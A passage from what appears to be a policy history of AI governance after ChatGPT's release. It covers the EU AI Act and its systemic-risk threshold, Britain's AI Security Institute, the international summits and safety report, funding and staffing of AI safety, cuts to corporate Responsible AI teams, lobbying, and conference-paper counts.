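| Council's position | Agreed 18 November 2022, adopted 6 December | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow in a later act |
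| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Duties for all foundation models in the law itself |
| Final law | Published July 2024 | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with "systemic risk" |

*EU AI Act foundation models and almost at the finish line*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, presents the Act's extension to foundation models as a response to ChatGPT. This fairly describes Parliament's text, but the Council had already extended the law to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT most likely influenced the form of the rules, which moved from a later act into the law itself and shifted their focus from particular uses to the models.

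The idea of systemic risk came later still. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, defined it as a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously harm society as a whole. The draft presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order four weeks earlier. Developers of models with systemic risk would have to look for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A new AI Office within the Commission would enforce the rules.

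In the final law, negotiators lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, which outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had already passed. They also limited compulsory testing to models with systemic risk, whereas the November draft had required it of all general-purpose models. One of the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", so a law first drafted with hiring software and face recognition in mind now refers to loss of control. GPT-4, the pause letter, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit all came between the Council's position and the November draft, so the release of ChatGPT explains only part of the change.

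### The country that changed its mind

France nearly stopped these rules from passing. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France itself had proposed bringing such models into the law 18 months earlier.

Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Macron had supported technology start-ups for years, so he may have needed little persuasion from Cédric O.

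Investors were funding companies like Mistral partly because of ChatGPT's success. The chatbot therefore strengthened both sides of the negotiation, by alarming members of Parliament and giving France a national company to protect. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the binding rules, though in a lighter form than some in Parliament had wanted.

ChatGPT did not obviously speed up the AI Act. Parliament's committees voted later than planned, and the wish to finish before the European elections of June 2024 is enough to explain the December deal. Baldridge and Sandhu, in *Redefining AI governance*, wrote at the end of 2023 that the chatbot had caused "new upheavals" for laws already in progress in Europe and Canada. Canada's bill, introduced in June 2022, died in January 2025 without a final vote.

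### Delays and simplifications

Pressure to loosen the AI Act grew soon after it became law. In the first half of 2025, according to Kraus, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI, the Trump administration lobbied against the Act, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), nearly twice as many as in June 2023.

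The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (Şeker, 2026, *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*). Other amendments were less favourable to companies. They banned tools that undress people in photographs and shortened a proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content.

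The official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The AI Act requires, for instance, that a high-risk system be trained on data of suitable quality, and standards specify which checks satisfy that requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one.

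Critics disagree about whether the omnibus went too far. Raposo (2026), a law scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels has only gained time. But someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan because of a biased system could fairly complain that 16 more months without protection is a real change.

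The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable. They began to apply in August 2025, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement started on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. There are no official standards for these models, and the Commission has not requested any. It relies instead on a code of practice that experts drafted with the companies' involvement. The code lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

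The part of the AI Act that Europe wrote mostly after ChatGPT's release is in force, but much of the older part, which contains the Act's main protections for Responsible AI, is not yet in force. This may be because it is easier to agree a code with a handful of model developers than to write standards for every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI, so it does not necessarily reflect a preference for AI safety.

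### Britain from white paper to institute

Britain started with a much lighter approach. On 29 March 2023, the day news of the pause letter spread, the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, and planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. It had set out most of this in a July 2022 paper, before ChatGPT's release. Loss of control was a minor subject in both papers.

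ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in a second policy, the taskforce on foundation models that ministers announced in March 2023. In April they gave it an initial £100 million. The announcement used ChatGPT and Google's Bard to explain foundation models. Safety was part of the plan, but ministers wrote mostly about building national expertise and helping public services and businesses adopt the technology. They compared the taskforce to the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

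Its purpose changed within a few months.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, calls in the *Financial Times* for a slower race towards "God-like AI" |
| 24 April | The government funds the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk |
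| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| September | The taskforce, now called the Frontier AI Taskforce, reports on its first months |
| 2 November | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute as its successor |

Downing Street said that at their 24 May meeting, Sunak and the three executives discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". After the Statement on AI Risk appeared, Sunak told the public that the government was looking at such warnings very carefully. In a speech on 26 October, he repeated the Statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war to help make the case for a new public body, but added that experts disagreed and that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

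These documents are good evidence that company leaders and prominent scientists influenced the choice of subject. They are weaker evidence of who persuaded Sunak, because a prime minister also receives unpublished advice. He may already have been partly convinced, since he chose a taskforce chair who had argued in print for slowing the race down. The executives' May meeting cannot have inspired the taskforce, which already had its funding, but it could have influenced the summit, which Sunak announced two weeks later.

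Sunak also had economic reasons for promoting AI safety. In June he told technology companies that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which would have given the country a leading role in a growing industry after Brexit. This ambition gave the Treasury a reason to fund work that safety researchers had sought for years, though cynics could call the ambition branding.

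The institute's founding document listed four subjects for testing: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The institute could not order a company to do anything. Sunak argued that companies should not "mark their own homework", yet the institute depended on them for access to their models, and in April 2024 Politico reported that many had not given this access before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had worked together to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

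ChatGPT therefore led Britain to create an institution, but Britain remained reluctant to pass a law. In October 2023 Sunak promised not to rush to regulate. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models and won the election of July 2024, but Kraus found that its government was still delaying legislation in August 2025.

### A new name for the British institute

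On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change around the Munich Security Conference, three days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained of "hand-wringing about safety". The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name four months later.

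The timing supports the view that Britain was retreating to please Washington, as does the institute's statement that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus considers that statement a retreat from the institute's 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation, but he also acknowledges the opposing argument that the change was largely branding.

The institute's later work supports the second view, at least on AI safety. It kept testing whether models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. It also kept its research on loss of control, which a government abandoning AI safety would probably have cut because it sounded the most like science fiction. In July 2025 it announced a fund for work on alignment, meaning methods of making AI systems do what people intend. Hogarth remained as chair.

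The institute did drop fairness from its agenda, however. It still studied some social harms, such as political persuasion by chatbots and people's emotional dependence on them, but British officials could no longer turn to it for tests of racial bias in new models. Much like the reversal in Washington, the renaming was a retreat from part of Responsible AI rather than from AI safety.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

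The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Four years earlier, G20 leaders had endorsed AI principles that contained no comparable warning.

The Bletchley Declaration also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but the organisers had chosen frontier AI as the summit's subject. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak saying that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

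| Summit | Official title | Main declaration | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "Safe, innovative and inclusive" AI | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, but China did not |
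| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | About 60 countries, but neither Britain nor the United States |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Wider access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 countries, including China and the United States |

Seoul produced firmer safety promises than Bletchley, although the summits' titles suggest a steady move away from safety. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, agreed in Seoul to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to release a model if they could not make it safer. Two years later in Delhi, AI companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both Delhi promises are useful, especially for countries poorly served by English-language testing, but neither would prevent a dangerous release.

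The two countries that refused to sign the Paris declaration, the United States and Britain, had different reasons. Vance attacked excessive regulation and warned that restricting AI would paralyse a promising technology. Britain's government complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and paid too little attention to national security. Because the text was mostly about access, ethics and the environment, refusing to sign it was not a rejection of AI safety, and Britain could present its refusal as a demand for more work on safety.

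More governments signed the declarations as the summits' subject moved from catastrophe to opportunity. This is unsurprising, because a government gives up almost nothing by declaring that AI should benefit everyone. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how seriously governments took the risks.

Each host chose its own agenda, so differences between the summits partly reflect French or Indian priorities. The G7 allows a more consistent comparison over time because the same seven countries meet every year. Kraus finds that its leaders hardly discussed AI at their 2021 and 2022 summits. In 2023 they started the Hiroshima AI Process on generative AI, which produced a voluntary code for developers that includes tests for biological threats and self-replicating models. In 2025 they issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety".

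Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the change to Donald Trump's return to office. France was planning the Paris summit and had turned against binding rules for general-purpose models well before the American election of November 2024. Fear of missing out on AI's profits had been growing since ChatGPT's release, alongside fear of AI's dangers.

### The network and the International AI Safety Report

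Governments at the Seoul summit agreed to link their safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. ChatGPT set in motion less new work than the number of institutes suggests. Singapore's institute, for example, had opened in June 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre and took its new name in May 2024. Kenya joined the network before announcing any details of an institute.

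The members have run tests together, including one in July 2025 on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with cyberattacks. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Australia had announced a new institute with "safety" in its title a few weeks earlier, so not every government had dropped the word.

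The International AI Safety Report may be the Bletchley summit's most lasting result. Governments at the summit asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. The review was partly modelled on the UN's climate panel and was meant to describe the evidence without recommending policies. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the Delhi summit. About a hundred experts worked on each full edition, with advisers nominated by some thirty countries.

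The report has continued even though the summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles. Ministers in small countries can use it to review the evidence without relying on an account written by an AI company. It has not ended the disagreements. In the 2025 edition, the experts reported that they differed widely on how likely loss of control was and when it might happen. The United States did not back the 2026 edition.

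The report's scope also narrowed. The first full report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on weapons and loss of control. The second concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and dropped the separate sections on the first four subjects. The experts made this change because other bodies already study these harms, but the effect was much the same as at the British institute.

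### Where ChatGPT made a difference

The British taskforce and the G7's Hiroshima process are the policies that ChatGPT most plausibly started. Both began within six months of its release and concerned the kind of AI it had made famous. The summits, the institutes and the international report followed from the taskforce and the warnings of 2023, so ChatGPT contributed to them less directly. Without ChatGPT, some government would probably still have founded a testing body eventually, perhaps after GPT-4 or a serious accident, but it is much less likely that 28 countries would have met at Bletchley in 2023.

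Clear cases of acceleration are harder to find. The AI Act as a whole did not move faster, but its duties for general-purpose models probably came sooner, because the Council had planned to settle them in a later act, after an assessment that could easily have taken years.

The strongest evidence is that ChatGPT's release redirected policies already under way. The European Union was already going to regulate general-purpose AI as a component of high-risk products, but it ended up regulating the most capable models as a danger in themselves. Britain's taskforce changed from a programme mainly for adopting AI into one for testing it. The British change was due more to the scientists and executives who spoke to ministers in the spring of 2023 than to the chatbot, although ministers might not have given them so much time if ChatGPT had not made them famous.

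## Records of money, staff and company behaviour

Donors and governments put far more money into AI safety after ChatGPT's release, but the largest increases in grants came in 2025 and 2026, long after the first rush of attention. Between late 2022 and late 2023, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut or broke up teams that worked on Responsible AI.

### Grants for AI safety

Nobody keeps official accounts for the field. All but the last three rows of the table come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, which combines earlier estimates with data from the main donors' grant databases. It counts work on the risks of advanced AI, such as extinction, and leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. The last three rows give later figures from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest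 funder. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending on AI safety by the effective altruism movement |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Grants from three main funds |
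| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's grants for technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | The same |

Only the last three rows measure the same thing. The 2024 grant figure covers a single funder and uses a broader definition of the field, so it does not show that grants doubled from 2023. The forum post lists only $46 million from that funder for 2023.

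A few donors can also greatly change the totals. The FTX Future Fund, funded by a cryptocurrency fortune, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release, so a comparison of 2022 with 2023 combines ChatGPT's effect with that of losing a major donor. The forum post's chart omits cryptocurrency worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Including that gift would make 2021 look like the peak of the period before 2026.

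The growth since 2024 is much clearer. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. AI safety's share of its giving has also grown. By the forum post's count, that share was about 12% of everything the funder had ever given. In 2025 it was about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports for all causes.

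The head of this grantmaking attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI, agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and a wish to prepare the field for new donors. ChatGPT helped create that revenue, but the other reasons concern much later models. The funder's own account therefore suggests that funding in 2025 and 2026 would be a poor measure of the effect of the 2022 release.

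Other donors are also giving more. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, forecasts $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Longview figure is double a half-year total, and some money may be counted under more than one funder. If the second forecast is roughly right, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will be one of the largest funders of AI safety.

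### Responsible AI and public money

There is no comparable tally of funding for Responsible AI, so the record consists mostly of announcements. In 2017 a group of donors set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. On 1 November 2023, as Kamala Harris spoke in London, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 a similar coalition called Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025.

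The pledges grew after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 pledge was clearly part of that autumn's politics. But a joint pledge can include grants its members had already planned, so the new money may be considerably less than the announced total.

Research councils' funding changed less. Britain's research funder, UKRI, put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020 and £31 million into a consortium called Responsible AI UK in 2023. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed in 2019 to spend $20 million on research into fairness. The foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems for 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. The programmes were about the same size before and after ChatGPT's release, but four programmes are too few to describe public research as a whole.

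The sharpest early change came from the British government. Its initial £100 million for its taskforce in April 2023, worth about $125 million, exceeded the $80 million that the three main philanthropic funds gave to AI safety in all of 2023, though the government did not have to spend the money within a year. The American institute, which signed agreements as a partner of the British one, had much less. Congress allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to set it up in the 2024 fiscal year.

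### A small sum beside the investment in AI

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 125 times what the three funds gave to AI safety that year. Private investment in American AI companies rose from about $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index. Coefficient's grants more than doubled over the same period, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.20 for every $1,000 of that investment.

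These ratios leave out other donors and what AI companies spend on their own safety research, but no plausible correction would close a gap of this size. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated the companies' spending at about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying guesses about team sizes by typical salaries and overheads. The investment figures are also too low, because they exclude the data centres that companies such as Google build from their own revenue.

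Climate change is perhaps a fairer comparison, since it also attracts philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, several times Coefficient's own grants and more than the other records can account for. A broader definition of AI safety is a more likely explanation than deliberate exaggeration, because the article was an appeal for donors and a lower figure would have strengthened it.

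### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the field's size in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one person. An earlier post by the same author gave the figures for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The author listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called "an intuitive guess" for each. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 49 others.

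The counts for 2022 and 2025 are not strictly comparable, because the later list includes organisations that the author had missed in 2022. His fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, implies about 340 people in 2022 rather than 300. For other work, a rate of about 30% a year implies around 230 people in 2022 rather than 100, so that part of the field may have roughly doubled to 500 instead of growing fivefold. But the fitted rates probably understate growth, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. This puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year of its founding. The true growth probably lies between what the fitted rates and the raw counts imply.

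Both counts leave out many people. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* omits company staff who work on safety only part of the time, and suggests that academic research may have grown faster than the organisations it tracked. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of groups were missing. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

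Technical work began to grow quickly around 2020, well before ChatGPT, while policy and advocacy work accelerated around 2023. This timing is what we would expect if the release mattered most for people who deal with governments.

### Cuts to Responsible AI teams

Elon Musk laid off about half of Twitter's staff on 4 November 2022, a week after buying the company. The layoffs included nearly all of a team of fewer than twenty people who studied the ethics of Twitter's algorithms. Its members had published evidence that Twitter's software cropped photographs in a biased way and amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in most of the countries the team examined. Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing over $4 million a day.

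Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and abolished it in March 2023, during 10,000 layoffs across the company. The team had helped designers apply Microsoft's internal rules on responsible AI to products. The newsletter Platformer, which reported the decision, had a recording of an executive telling the team that senior managers wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes those rules, and that it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work over six years.

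In September 2022, Meta closed a team of about two dozen people who examined the possible harms of new products. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. Meta said it continued to invest in safe and responsible development, and that the staff would keep supporting that work from their new positions.

ChatGPT cannot have caused several of these decisions, which came before its release. Technology companies were generally cutting costs in late 2022. The later decisions at Microsoft and Meta are more consistent with a response to the commercial race, since both companies were moving people and money towards generative AI. Moving ethics staff into product teams can be an improvement, because such staff had often complained of being brought in too late to change anything, but it can also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

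Company teams for AI safety were also at risk. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team on controlling superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. One of the former leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

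### What other organisations say they do

Responsible AI seems to have become more routine among organisations that use AI, most of which are not technology giants. In surveys of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations with no Responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The share that gave main responsibility for AI governance to a specialised role rose from 14% to 17%. (The report's highlights mistakenly describe this as growth of 17%.) On a four-point scale of how fully organisations had put Responsible AI into practice, the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, so most were still introducing it.

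The same leaders were less concerned about fairness than the policies might suggest.

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 | 2025 | Actively reduced, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Inaccurate output and security breaches hurt the organisation that uses the software, whereas unfairness mostly harms other people. In 2025 the survey added "autonomous or unintended system actions" as an answer, and 44% of respondents considered it relevant. Businesses had come to worry about a mild form of loss of control, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

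These results are leaders' reports about their own organisations, and they exclude China. Both survey waves came after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show what the release changed. The teams that Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut were also quite different from compliance staff at an insurance company, so the number of policies can rise while the number of in-house critics falls.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an outside rating of how much the developers of leading AI models disclose about matters such as training data and computing power. Their average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

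### AI risk in annual reports

British companies must describe their principal risks to shareholders each year, so their reports give a longer series than the surveys. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies. The companies were all incorporated in Britain and listed on the London or Aquis stock exchanges. About a third were in finance, many of them investment funds.

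| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports with substantive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The pattern closely fits the spread of generative AI. Mentions of AI risk rose slowly until 2022, doubled in reports that boards mostly drafted in the months after ChatGPT's release, and tripled in the first full reporting year after that. Large companies led the change. In 2025, AI risk appeared in 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, but in only 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, the exchange's more lightly regulated market for smaller firms.

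Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it explained how the risk might arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, the statement "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" would not qualify, but a report of spending £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU AI Act would. Only about one in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 contained a substantive disclosure about it.

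Even the detailed disclosures are weak evidence that companies changed their conduct. A board may add a sentence because investors expect it or competitors have one, and lawyers may advise vague wording to avoid liability. A careful company may write nothing. Only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused, which surely reflects what companies choose to publish more than how rarely AI causes harm.

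Most of the reported risks are to the company itself. In 2025 the most common category was competition and strategy, which appeared in 27.4% of reports, followed by cybersecurity. Effects on workers appeared in 8.5%, and the researchers' ten categories did not include loss of control. In a test, about 18% of the passages that the model labelled as risk were labelled wrongly, and a single person made the labels used to check it. Errors of that size could not produce the rise from 4.8% to 41.2%, but they make the small figures in the last column less reliable.

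### Lobbying and elections

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The newcomers in 2023 included Spotify, the delivery company DoorDash, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. American lobbyists must list the subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each or which side they take, so nobody can calculate how much was spent for or against regulation.

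*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) dates the first big AI super PAC to August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The super PAC's network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which followed within months, wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and some of its staff |
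| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million by early December 2026 | $23.3 million by 22 October 2026 |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The figures come from two Citation Needed pages, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which are part of a tracker by the writer Molly White. They understate Public First's resources because its parent non-profit does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the total the non-profit gave in June. Anthropic had given it $20 million by then. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections, though several employees, including Leike, who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, gave to the super PACs directly.

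Other totals are larger because they count different things. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that can hide their donors. This total includes money for other purposes and money not yet spent. The Center campaigns against large political donations, but most of its figure comes from public filings and announcements.

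More than a third of what the two networks spent up to October went to the Democratic primary contested by Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side could conclude much from the result. Both networks then became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. That month Sam Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

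## Publication counts and experiments on whether AI safety displaced AI ethics

After ChatGPT's release, donors gave more to AI safety, while several technology companies cut Responsible AI teams. By spring 2023, prominent AI ethics researchers were arguing that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Other researchers have since tested this claim, mainly by counting academic papers and showing people alarming headlines.

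### The displacement claim

Two days after news of the pause letter spread, four researchers whose work it cited published a reply through the DAIR Institute. They had written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which was at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests. They argued that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of prejudice through synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

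They also objected that warnings about "powerful digital minds" make software sound responsible instead of the companies that build it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that were already needed.

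The worry is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from August 2022, raised the possibility that stories about superintelligence, while important, distract from more pressing issues.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk leaves present harms unaddressed because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on future systems. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increases investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT increased investment in generative AI, and that this investment then made people more afraid of where the technology might lead. They added that more investment could pay for work on both present and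 future problems. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but their explanation is plausible.

Others argue that concerns about AI safety and AI ethics rose together. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. For instance, a senator who asks for a briefing on rogue AI may also hear about biased hiring software. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both safety and ethics, and ten foundations pledged $200 million for AI in the public interest two days after he signed it.

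The two sides may mean different things by displacement. Attention to present harms could have fallen, or it could have risen more slowly than it would have without the talk of extinction. Counts over time can show whether it fell, but testing whether the talk of extinction slowed its rise requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder.

### A count of 69,290 conference papers

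The largest publication count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), which covers papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning in general, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society.

A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro preferred this to a keyword search because "alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as making AI do what people intend. They defined ethics papers as those about harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety papers as those about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The model kept borderline papers in the ethics or safety category. A related model then reread the 8,374 papers in those two categories and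 removed any in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

A second model from a different family agreed with the first in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper, and in 85% on the later decision about side notes. One of the researchers then examined the disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared would have been missed.

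| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 |
| All other papers | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 |
| Total | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but by only 69, a margin that classification errors could easily reverse. Safety's share of papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Research usually takes months to reach a conference, so this timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it.

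Ethics papers made up roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers throughout, and there were many more of them because the conferences almost tripled in size. Safety's share rose as the share for the rest of machine learning fell, although the rest of the field also had far more papers than before. These figures do not show that safety displaced ethics in the sense of making it decline.

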